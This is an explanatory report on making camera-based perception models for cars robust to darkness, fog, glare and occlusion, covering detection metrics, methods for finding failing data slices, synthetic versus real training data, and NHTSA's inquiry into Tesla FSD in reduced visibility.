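# Synthetic and Real Data for Making Perception Models Robust

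## Perception models, hard conditions and kinds of training data

A perception model is a learned system that uses sensor data to describe a scene, such as which objects are in it and where. In a car, the input is usually a stream of camera images, sometimes joined by data from radar or from lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Other software uses the model's output to plan a path and apply the brakes, so it cannot react to an object the model misses. Perception models work well on clear days but less well in darkness, in fog, against a low sun, and when something hides part of an object (occlusion). Engineers try to make the models more robust, so that they stay accurate when conditions differ from those in the training data. Much of this work involves changing the training data. Real examples of the hard cases are scarce and expensive to collect, so developers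 also use synthetic data, which consists of training examples that software has altered, rendered or generated.

### What the models put out, and how to score it

A perception model receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, which suits things without a tidy outline, such as road surface or sky. Both are trained on labelled examples. Software compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference, so a wrong label pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

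Scoring a detector requires deciding whether each box it predicts is close enough to the true box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. The detection counts as correct under the common threshold of 0.5, but under a stricter threshold of 0.75 it counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as missed.

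Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Take a test set with four real pedestrians, for which a detector returns five boxes, sorted here by confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
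| 0.70 | no | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.60 | yes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.30 | no | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Accepting only boxes scored above 0.8 gives perfect precision but misses half the pedestrians. Accepting every box raises recall to 75% but adds two false alarms, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. It is the sum of the precision at each rise in recall, weighted by the size of the rise: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69 (69 on a scale of 0 to 100). The pedestrian the detector never found adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes, so if the same detector scored 81 on cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 75. Some benchmarks use a single IoU threshold and others average over several, so mAP figures from two benchmarks are rarely comparable.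 For segmentation, the standard score is mean IoU, which applies the same overlap measure to the pixels of each class.

All these scores are averages over a test set, and an average can hide poor performance on small groups within it. The running example is an invented pedestrian detector. Its test set holds 5,000 pedestrians by day, of whom it finds 92%, and 300 at night, of whom it finds 210, or 70%. Among the night pedestrians, 40 are more than half hidden, such as behind parked cars, and the detector finds 16 of these, or 40%. Its recall over all 5,300 pedestrians is 90.8%. If an engineer fixed all 24 misses among the 40, overall recall would rise only to 91.2%, a change that most readers of a results table would overlook. The 40 pedestrians form a slice, a subset of the data that shares a describable condition. Finding slices that nobody has thought of requires separate methods.

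### Too few examples, or too little signal

Why did the detector miss those 24 people? There are two quite different possibilities, and the choice of repair depends on which one holds.

Sometimes a model misses a pedestrian even though the image contains enough information to detect one. For example, headlights might light up a pair of legs below the bumper of a parked van. Anyone looking at the frame could point to the person, but the model never learned to connect lit legs with a pedestrian because its training set had few scenes like this. More training examples of such scenes should help.

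In the other case the sensor did not record enough information. A low sun can saturate part of the image, so that every pixel there has the maximum value regardless of what was in front of the camera. In deep darkness the difference between a dark coat and a dark wall can be smaller than the sensor's noise. Scenes with and without a pedestrian then produce practically the same pixel values, and no model can reliably tell them apart, however it is trained. Adding such frames to the training set with the label "pedestrian" may even do harm, because it rewards the model for guessing. Better exposure, a different sensor, a lower speed, or a warning to the driver can help.

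*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems on the road. In strong light or at night, cameras and lidar may not capture enough detail, and existing driving datasets contain few samples of such degraded sensor data because they consist mostly of filtered, clean recordings. Both problems can affect the same frame. They are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because a good model can combine faint evidence from many pixels or several frames and sometimes detects what a person would miss. Asking whether a human can see the pedestrian is therefore a rough test, but it is still worth doing before paying for more data.

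### A real case: driver assistance in glare and dust

Both causes have come up in an official investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system from the carmaker Tesla that drives under human supervision. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation after four reported crashes. NHTSA set out to assess whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and whether similar crashes had occurred.

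By the time the agency closed that phase in March 2026, the list had grown to nine crashes. One, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

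Strictly speaking, the alleged defect is the lack of a warning to the driver. When Tesla began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras are impaired and alert the driver. Such a system is useful when an image contains too little information, because software that cannot find the car ahead in a washed-out image may still be able to recognise that the image is washed out. But software that recognises bad images also has to learn from examples, and there may be too few of them.

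In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks about both sensing and data. It asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which depends largely on what the sensor records. It also asks how large the training, validation and test sets are for two visibility functions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and how many examples in each set show fog, glare or airborne dust. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

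Tesla has argued that it is making improvements. It found in its own analysis that a later update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 it also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If that is right, the technique fixes the signal, not the training data. NHTSA has asked for the technical description and the test results.

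NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary darkness and rain because headlights and wipers can deal with them, so the inquiry is about glare, fog and dust and provides little evidence about pedestrians at night. A failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes alone, and NHTSA believes such crashes could have been under-reported because Tesla described gaps in its internal data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for them. The agency also hasn't established how many of the nine came from missing signal and how many from missing examples.

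The engineering analysis that NHTSA began on 18 March 2026 was still open in early December, and the agency had not announced a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents. NHTSA must take this kind of step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. In August, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for eight of the letter's 24 questions to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The questions on detection distance and training examples kept their August deadline.

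### Distribution shift and three kinds of robustness

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. If training pairs of images x and labels y follow a distribution P(x, y), and the pairs in use follow Q(x, y), there is a shift whenever P and Q differ. Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes. If the invented detector were used in evening taxis, and half the pedestrians in its data were out at night, its recall would fall from 90.8% to 81% (halfway between 92% by day and 70% at night), even though its recall in each condition stayed the same. In other cases the new data contain things the training set did not, such as snow-covered cars.

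Researchers test robustness against three sorts of change, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

Natural conditions are those a car meets on the road, such as night, fog and dirt on the lens. Performance in these conditions is what ultimately matters, but it is hard to test because testers cannot set the density of natural fog while keeping the same pedestrians in the same places.

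Corruptions are degradations that software applies to clean images, such as blur, noise or artificial fog, usually at graded strengths. They are easy to produce and repeat, but they may not resemble real conditions. Wang and colleagues point out that ice and water droplets can block a sensor in real snow, which existing simulated benchmarks do not account for. They recorded snow, fog and night scenes around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 and compared them with simulated versions of the same conditions, which looked noticeably different.

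Adversarial changes are small alterations that an algorithm optimises to make a particular model fail, often using the model's own gradients (which measure how each pixel affects the output). The car industry has given them little attention, mostly because developers doubt that such attacks are realistic, according to *A-BDD* (2024), a paper on artificially weathered driving images. The paper predicts that interest will grow as the EU AI Act and ISO PAS 8800, a safety standard for AI in road vehicles, are put into practice. It also reports that gains in robustness to corruptions can carry over to adversarial changes, and vice versa. However, no known method of augmentation (adding altered images to the training set) improves robustness consistently across datasets and kinds of shift. Developers who want a detector to work in fog therefore need to test it in those conditions.

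### Four kinds of training data

If the problem is a shortage of training examples, the missing ones can come from four sources. These sources differ in how their images are produced and labeled.

| Kind of data | Source of the pixels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Real | A sensor in the world | People, often correcting a model's first draft |
| Altered real | A sensor, then software that applies rules or an optical model | The original image's labels, carried over |
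| Rendered | A graphics engine that draws a 3D scene | The scene description, which holds every object's position |
| Generated | A neural network that learned from many real images | The boxes, maps or text that steered the network, or a later labelling step |

Suppose the developers of the invented detector want a thousand more examples of pedestrians at night who are more than half hidden. To collect real data, they send cars out after dark and pay people to draw the boxes. The images are real, but the labels may be incomplete, because an annotator working from a dark frame may miss the same people the detector missed. Collection is also slow because the driver cannot arrange for pedestrians to step out from behind vans. *A-BDD* adds that critical scenes are hard to find in a fleet's raw recordings even after they have been captured.

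A labelled real image can be altered to show harder conditions, for example by darkening a daytime street photograph with a half-hidden pedestrian, and its bounding boxes can be reused without new annotation. A-BDD adds rain, fog, overcast skies or sun glare to daytime, fair-weather images from BDD100K, a large public driving dataset. It keeps the original annotations on the grounds that most of its effects do not significantly alter or obscure the objects. This is less likely to hold for stronger effects. Thick artificial fog can erase a distant car but leave its box, so the label marks an object that is no longer visible. A-BDD leaves out night scenes because its techniques would probably have given poor results there.

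In a simulator, developers can place a human figure behind a van, set the time to midnight and render as many views as they like. The software records the figure's position and the exact fraction of it that the van covers, which no human annotator could measure as precisely. However, the images are only as realistic as the engine's models of skin, wet asphalt and headlight glare. Perception models trained on synthetic images tend to lose accuracy on real ones, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. *A-BDD* argues that for safety-critical uses, developers need rigorous evidence that fully synthetic data reflect the real distribution, and that producing this evidence remains a challenge.

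Generated images come from a network that has learned what photographs look like and produces new ones from a text prompt or a layout of boxes. They can look very convincing. The same networks can repaint an existing photograph, for example turning day into night. The result still counts as generated data, because the network chooses the new pixels and may change more than the lighting. *A-BDD* found that with style transfer, an earlier technique of this family, it is hard to set the strength of the rain or fog, and someone has to check afterwards that the original objects are still there. If developers ask for a pedestrian behind a van and the network draws only the van, the pedestrian's box still goes into the training set, with no pedestrian inside it.

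## Finding the conditions in which a model fails

Developers who want to repair a perception model must first find where it fails. They usually start with conditions they can name, such as night or rain, and score the model on each. Then they search its errors for other kinds of data on which it does poorly that nobody had thought of. Once they suspect a condition, they can vary it gradually while keeping everything else the same, to see when performance drops.

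### Scoring known conditions

A slice may contain too few objects to give a reliable score. The invented detector's recall of 40% on night pedestrians who are more than half hidden was measured on 40 people, and would probably have been different on another 40 people.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For a share p measured on n cases, its two ends are

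(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. The invented detector's results look like this:

| Slice | Pedestrians found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4,600 of 5,000 | 92% | 91 to 93% |
| Night, all | 210 of 300 | 70% | 65 to 75% |
| Night, at most half hidden | 194 of 260 | 75% | 69 to 80% |
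| Night, more than half hidden | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26 to 55% |

The last two intervals do not overlap, so the detector is almost certainly worse at finding the hidden people, but it is unclear how much worse. If a repaired model found 20 of the 40, its recall of 50% would still lie inside the old interval, and the developers could not tell whether the model had improved or the result was due to chance. To estimate a recall of about 40% to within 5 percentage points, they need roughly 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05², or about 370 cases, nine times as many as they have.

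Even that assumes the cases are independent. Forty boxes from consecutive video frames of the same three people behind the same van contain much less information than forty separate encounters, so the formula gives too narrow an interval for them.

A low score also doesn't show which condition caused it. The developers should measure the detector's recall on equally occluded pedestrians in daylight. If that is also near 40%, the problem is occlusion, and a thousand new night images would not be worth buying.

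### The danger of testing many slices

Ten attributes with three possible values each yield 3,675 slices defined by up to three attributes, and the model will appear to perform poorly on some of them by chance.

Suppose a detector has a true recall of 70% everywhere, and its developers score it on 1,000 separate slices of 40 pedestrians each. About six slices will show a recall of 50% or less by chance. With only ten pedestrians per slice, about 150 will. A developer who sorts the slices by recall will see these false weaknesses at the top of the list and may spend the data budget on them.

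Statistical corrections reduce the risk of flagging slices that look weak only by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 slices a result needs a p-value below 0.00005 instead of 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the slices it flags. The simplest safeguard is to search for weak slices in one part of the data and test them on another. This is harder for rare conditions because it splits an already small sample.

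### Clustering errors by appearance

Many of the conditions in which a model fails are not labeled in the dataset, so they can't be found by filtering images by label. The first widely used methods for finding them start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each image so that similar images get similar lists. If many of the images a model gets wrong have similar embeddings, the errors may share a cause.

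*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups images using embeddings from CLIP, a network that was trained on pairs of images and captions and places images and text in the same space. Each group has its own location in that space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model predictions, so it tends to collect images that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way. To describe a group, *Domino* averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder.

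The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weak slices, created, for instance, by making one subclass rare in the training data. The cases covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino recovered the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. The researchers warned that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security, since it can miss failures.

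Later comparisons found larger problems. A common score is precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Domino's precision at 10 was 0.90 and 1.00 on two simple benchmarks, each with one obvious misleading cue, but only 0.24 to 0.27 on NICO++, where objects appear in many contexts. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied Domino to a classifier's errors on celebrity portraits, and the top slice contained 64% of all the misses. A slice that broad is close to a plain list of errors, and developers cannot collect data for it.

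People also have to interpret the clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants 40 groups, or slices, of an object detection model's errors and asked them to describe where the model was weak. They then checked the descriptions on new images. Participants who saw slices from Domino or PlaneSpot, a similar algorithm, were right more often than those who saw a random sample of errors. But descriptions that matched more of the images in a slice were not significantly more likely to be correct. For example, even if 18 of 20 missed pedestrians carry umbrellas, the detector may still find most pedestrians with umbrellas. Participants also often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

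Detectors are harder to analyze because one street photograph may contain nine correct detections and one miss, and a single embedding of the whole image cannot separate them. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan et al., 2025) instead computes one embedding for each detection and another for a region twice its size. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and only the wider crop showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. A later clustering method, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026), ties the clusters more closely to a model's reasoning, but it applies only to classifiers that predict named concepts before the final label.

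### Tagging the images first

A different approach is to describe every image in words and then look for words that correlate with the model's errors. Each slice has a readable definition from the start, such as "object partly visible, background cluttered, image dark".

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) automates this with a GPT model. The GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, then tags every image. A search algorithm goes through combinations of tags, starting with single tags and adding one at a time. It drops any combination with fewer than ten images, since adding more tags can never increase that number. For a detector, a combination counts as an error slice if the average IoU on its images is at least 0.2 below the overall average.

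On the cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a driving dataset, this procedure returned 4,808 error slices for the detector YOLOv8 and between 2,014 and 2,918 for each of three others. That is too many to review, and many overlap. Some are probably noise, because a slice needs only ten images and the procedure does not correct for the number of slices. The 15% false-alarm rate in the recall example does not apply directly here, because IoU varies differently. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags will not change a slice's average, which is reasonable for a slice of hundreds of images but less so for one of ten.

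When the researchers fine-tuned a detector on 500 additional images from the weakest slices, its mAP rose from 65.1 to 68.3, compared with 65.5 for 500 random images. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average between the four detectors, but by only 31% between three image classifiers. The researchers attribute the detectors' agreement to difficulties inherent in the task. If they are right, some of these slices may be weak because the images lack signal, not because there are too few examples, and more data would help little. But similar gaps in the detectors' training data could also explain the agreement.

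#### Predefined dimensions

Safety engineers often already have a list of conditions that a system must handle, known as its operational design domain. For pedestrians, the list might include age, clothing colour and degree of occlusion. Gannamaneni and colleagues restricted the search to such a list. They used CLIP to tag each object and then searched combinations of up to two tags for high error rates.

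Automatic tags are often wrong, which dilutes a weak slice with objects that don't belong in it. Suppose the invented detector truly misses 60% of the hidden night pedestrians and 25% of the others. Of the people whom software tags as hidden, 70% really are, and of those it tags as not hidden, 95% really are not. The miss rate in the group tagged "hidden" will then be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25%, or 49.5%, and in the other group 26.75%. The weakness looks smaller than it is. Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse the calculation:

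(49.5% × 0.95 − 26.75% × 0.30) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 60%.

The researchers estimate the accuracy of the tags by having people check 60 samples per attribute. The correction assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but they found that this isn't always true. For example, both could easily get a dark, blurry figure wrong.

On the celebrity portraits, whose attributes people had already labelled, the method's top seven slices included the six on which the classifier truly performed worst. All involved hats, which apparently led the classifier to report an object instead of a person. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The raw tags gave an estimate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. The correction can also overshoot. For people with hats and no beard, it gave an estimate of 69% when the true rate was 51%.

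The researchers also tested a pedestrian detector on BDD100K. Of the five top-ranked slices, the worst held 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated error rate of 22%, against about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of weak slices. Some tags were unreliable. CLIP recognised only an estimated 42% of the blurry pedestrians as blurry. The researchers also left out small pedestrians, so these results reveal little about people far away. The search only covers attributes on a predefined list, so it will not find a weakness with umbrellas if nobody lists them.

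### Generating hypotheses and checking them

Tags describe relations between objects poorly. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" fit both a bicycle behind a person and one behind a parked car, but a detector may fail on only one of these. GH-ESD, a method Zhang and colleagues developed at Apple, uses whole sentences instead.

A language model first lists situations that are likely to be hard for the task, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also captions regions of the actual images, and a language model turns recurring features of the captions into more hypotheses. To check a hypothesis, the vision-language model answers yes or no to whether it applies to each object, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the object's score. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as this score rises. GH-ESD uses only scores above 0.5, fits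 straight lines within a sliding window of similar scores, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

Choosing the steepest of many slopes makes the chance findings described earlier more likely, especially because a window may hold as few as five objects. The researchers therefore also tried a rank correlation with a significance threshold. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about the same (0.78 against 0.77), and it remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

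For a benchmark, three computer vision researchers defined 21 detection weaknesses from the errors of several models on about 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the matching objects in this and a parallel set for segmentation. GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73. HiBug2 reached 0.63, and an adapted clustering method, FACTS, 0.28. The difference in the length of the lists matters more in practice:

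| Method | Slices returned | Share matching a known weakness | Share of known weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

A language model judged these matches, using a loose standard for HiBug2. The benchmark is also easier than real use, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with correct answers for every object outside the defined slices, which left no other errors to complicate the search.

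GH-ESD did worse on false alarms (0.64) than on missed objects (0.79). It also needs enough examples to test each hypothesis. The hypothesis that a detector misses cars severely hidden by trees remained undecided because the data contained too few such cars. This is a serious limitation for rare conditions, which are often suspected weaknesses precisely because the data contain so few examples of them. Most of the method's success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on that knowledge alone scored 0.62, while those drawn from the images alone scored 0.21. An engineer who writes down twenty plausible hard cases and checks each one may therefore get a good part of the benefit.

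### Turning down the light

Search methods can identify "pedestrians at night" as a condition in which a model fails, but night covers everything from a lit shopping street to an unlit country road. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) measured how a detector's performance changes with the amount of light. The researchers used AODRaw, a collection of raw photographs, which hold the sensor's readings before the camera turns them into an ordinary picture. They used these readings to calculate how many electrons the light had released in each pixel, then averaged this number over the box around each person.

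The researchers first scored the dataset's own detector on real images. They divided the people into ten brightness ranges with about 500 correct detections each. The mAP stayed between 28 and 35 from the darkest range (3 to 34 electrons) to the brightest (above 5,000). It varied far more with size, from 11 for the smallest people to above 55 for the largest.

Pais and colleagues caution that the curve may be flat because there were too few dark examples, with fewer than 100 people averaging below 100 electrons. This seems to conflict with their results, which list three ranges below 96 electrons with about 500 correct detections in each. The real data may therefore be better evidence than they suggest.

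They then darkened images of 500 brightly lit people, each to a series of exact light levels. Their software reduces the number of electrons at random, as weaker light would, so that the noise matches a real sensor's. Only the light changes, while size, pose and background stay the same. They did this once with the camera's gain (the factor that converts electrons into pixel values) unchanged, and once with the gain raised to compensate, as a camera's automatic settings would.

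| Mean electrons per pixel | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 29 | 29 |
| 312 | 27 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 33 | 18 | 27 |
| 14 | 10 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

With unchanged gain, mAP fell from about 30 at 1,000 electrons to 10 or less near 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector detected no people. This is the study's main result, but it depends on the gain staying fixed. When the gain was raised (last column), mAP fell by only about 35% between 235 and 2 electrons and never reached zero. This smaller drop is also consistent with the flat scores on real photographs, presumably because the camera had already adjusted its settings when it took them.

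Raising the gain multiplies the signal and reduces rounding when it is stored, but adds no light. If that is enough to lift mAP from 0 to 22 at 5 electrons, much of the information was already available, but the detector could not use it at such low pixel values. Training on images with such low values, or rescaling them, might solve that part of the problem. The remaining drop, from about 30 to 19 at 2 electrons, is more likely to reflect a true loss of signal.

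All this depends on whether artificial darkness affects the detector as real darkness does. To check, the researchers paired 500 brightly lit people with 500 people of similar size in real dark images, then darkened the bright images to the same light level and matched the gain. Over three repeats with different people, the average mAP was 31 ± 1 on the synthetic images and 30 ± 2 on the real ones. Dimming without realistic noise gave 33 ± 1, which made the task slightly too easy.

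The synthetic and real results no longer agreed at strict overlap thresholds. When a detection counted only at an IoU of 0.8 or more, average precision was 18 on synthetic images and 15 on real ones, and the error bars did not overlap. The detector may be responding to some difference between the images. Or annotators may draw less exact boxes on dark photographs, while the artificially darkened images keep the boxes drawn on the well-lit originals. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

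Equal average scores do not prove that the detector fails on the same people for the same reasons. The check also used images with adjusted gain. At the same light levels, images with unchanged gain scored only 26 ± 1, clearly below the real ones. The check therefore supports the gentle curve, not the collapse to zero. The gentle curve is the one to use for a car whose camera sets its own gain.

### Looking for a safe operating limit

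A carmaker may want to know how bad conditions can get before the system should slow down or hand over control. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) proposed a way to find this limit. They took 100 clear images, 60 of them from dashcams, and used software to add fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness. For each image, they raised the strength of the effect in steps of 2.5% until the detector gave an object a different class or position than it had on the clear image. The model's score for each condition is the average strength at which it first failed.

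Across all seven conditions, the detector Faster R-CNN averaged 71.9%, two versions of YOLO about 43%, and Detectron2 39.6%. In fog, Faster R-CNN first failed at 70% on average, which Pettersen and Zhu present as a limit above which relying on the model is dangerous.

As a safety limit, 70% is much too high. It is an average, so many images fail earlier. For example, three images that fail at 40%, 70% and 100% average 70%, but a car that kept driving until 70% would already have failed in the first scene. Failure points varied widely in the study, with a standard deviation of 25 points for Detectron2 in fog and more than 30 for two combinations of model and condition. A usable limit would be the strength at which, say, 1% of images have failed, and 100 images are far too few to estimate that.

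The definition of failure is also lenient. It counts only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector could stop detecting a half-hidden pedestrian in light fog and still pass if it found the car in front. It also ignores any pedestrian the detector had already missed in the clear image.

The strength scale also has problems. With simulated snow, all four models' confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then gradually recovered, so a higher setting did not always mean a harder image. With rain, confidence dropped suddenly near 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these jumps to the software and note that the settings still need to be calibrated against measurements of real weather, such as visibility in metres for fog. Until someone does this, a car cannot match the conditions on the road to a setting such as 70% fog.

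The method is more useful for comparing versions of one model under identical images and settings. Pettersen and Zhu tested a racing team's cone detector before and after training it on synthetic bad weather. Its average score over the seven conditions rose from 83.9% to 89.6%, and later rounds of training didn't raise it further. Only the separate scores showed that the detector had become worse in snow, where the original model scored 72.4% and no retrained version scored above 69.7%.

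## Deciding what data is missing and collecting it from the world

Once developers have found a weak slice, they still need to know whether more training data would fix it. Collecting and labelling hard cases is slow, so a few quick checks are worth doing first.

### Checking whether data is the remedy

The simplest check is whether people who don't know where the missed objects are can find them in the failing images.

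Annotators often can't tell what parts of a night image show. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) introduced Dark Zurich, a set of street images that includes 201 night scenes labelled with the help of daytime photographs of the same places. The annotators marked about a quarter of the labelled pixels (90.2 million of 366.8 million) as impossible to identify reliably from the night image.

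Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) measured how much unreadable image regions matter in *ACDC*, a dataset of street scenes in fog, darkness, rain and snow. They used a score that rewards a segmentation model for reporting low confidence on unreadable pixels. When they gave the model the exact locations of those pixels, its score rose by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow. Missing signal therefore seems to explain more of the errors at night than in rain. But even with this help, the night score was only 67 out of 100, so many errors remained in parts of the image that people could read.

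The labels may also be wrong. According to the Dark Zurich paper, about 70% of the 345 night images with pixel-level labels in BDD100K contain severe labelling errors, especially in dark regions. In a test set, such errors also cause correct predictions to be marked wrong. Adding more images labelled by the same process would not help.

A second sensor can settle some doubtful cases. If lidar returns a person-sized cluster of points beside the van, someone was probably there, and developers can look for any trace of them in the camera image. If they find none, the problem is that the image lacks the signal needed to detect the person.

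The second sensor has to work in the condition being checked, though. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber et al., 2019) compared several sensors on one test car. Lidar supplies its own light and works well at night, but in fog with visibility below 50 metres it reached only about 25 metres, so a lack of lidar points in such fog is poor evidence that the road was empty. The car also had a gated camera, which emits a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. In dense fog, removing this camera from a detector that combined all the sensors lowered accuracy by 4 to 9%, while removing the lidar raised it by 4 to 6%.

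### The pilot learning curve

If the images and labels look sound, developers can add a small batch of hard cases to the training data and see whether the score changes. They train the model on a quarter, a half and all of the hard cases they have, keep everything else the same, and test each version on the same reserved images. If the score is still rising when all the cases are included, that suggests more data will help. If it levels off well below the daylight score, the cause may be bad labels, missing signal or a model that is too small.

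Sakaridis and colleagues published a curve of this kind for a segmentation model:

| Labelled ACDC images used | Mean IoU, all classes | Sky | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear-weather data only) | 38.0 | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| 100 | 47.1 | 87.7 | 42.5 |
| 200 | 49.3 | 90.2 | 45.4 |
| 1,600 | 55.3 | 92.5 | 51.1 |

From 100 images onwards, each doubling added about 2 points. At that rate, the next 2 points would take another 1,600 images. An ACDC image took 3.3 hours to label on average, so labeling them would take about 5,300 hours.

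The first 100 images raised the mean by 9 points, with a large contribution from the sky class, but did not improve the score for people, which a pedestrian-detection team would care about. The first row comes from a model trained on a different dataset, Cityscapes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding images. Still, a pilot should be scored on the slice of data where the model needs to improve.

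Suppose the developers of the invented detector gather 160 new training examples of night pedestrians who are more than half hidden. Recall for such pedestrians reaches 44% with 40 of the examples, 48% with 80 and 52% with all 160. If each doubling keeps adding 4 points, the detector will need about 3,600 examples to reach 70%, its recall for night pedestrians in general. This is a rough estimate because the gain per doubling may change long before then.

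The measurement is also noisy. With 370 test cases, each recall figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a 4-point difference could be chance. Comparing the versions pedestrian by pedestrian removes some of that noise, as does repeating each run with a different random subset.

### Writing a specification

A phrase such as "more night data" leaves too much to the people who collect it. They might return with a thousand images of pedestrians in full view under street lamps. A specification for the invented detector could look like this:

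| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Object | Pedestrians, adults and children |
| Condition | Night, on lit streets and on streets with headlights only |
| Severity | 50 to 90% hidden, spread evenly over the range, mostly by parked vehicles |
| Viewpoint | The car's own front camera, 10 to 50 metres away |
| Labels | Box drawn by the existing rules, share of the body hidden, type of lighting |
| Training quantity | 1,000 separate encounters, at most three frames from each |
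| Empty scenes | 1,000 frames of similar parked vehicles with nobody behind them |
| Reserved test portion | 400 further encounters on other streets, plus empty scenes |

The data includes scenes with no pedestrian behind the van because a detector trained only on vans with people behind them may learn to report a pedestrian at every van. The upper limit of 90% occlusion excludes frames in which the pedestrian is barely visible. Labels must follow the existing rules because a detector trained on boxes around the visible legs learns to predict different boxes from one trained on boxes around the whole body.

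The new data also has to come from the exact condition that is missing, since similar conditions are a poor substitute. In ACDC, a model trained on night images scored 59 on night scenes, while models trained only on fog, rain or snow scored between 38 and 46 on them.

Developers should set the test portion aside before anyone trains on the new data, and separate it from the training portion by place. Sakaridis and colleagues kept training and test images geographically apart, even across different kinds of weather. Bijelic and colleagues divided their data by whole recordings. Splitting frames at random would put near-copies of the same scene in both the training and test sets and make the repair look better than it is.

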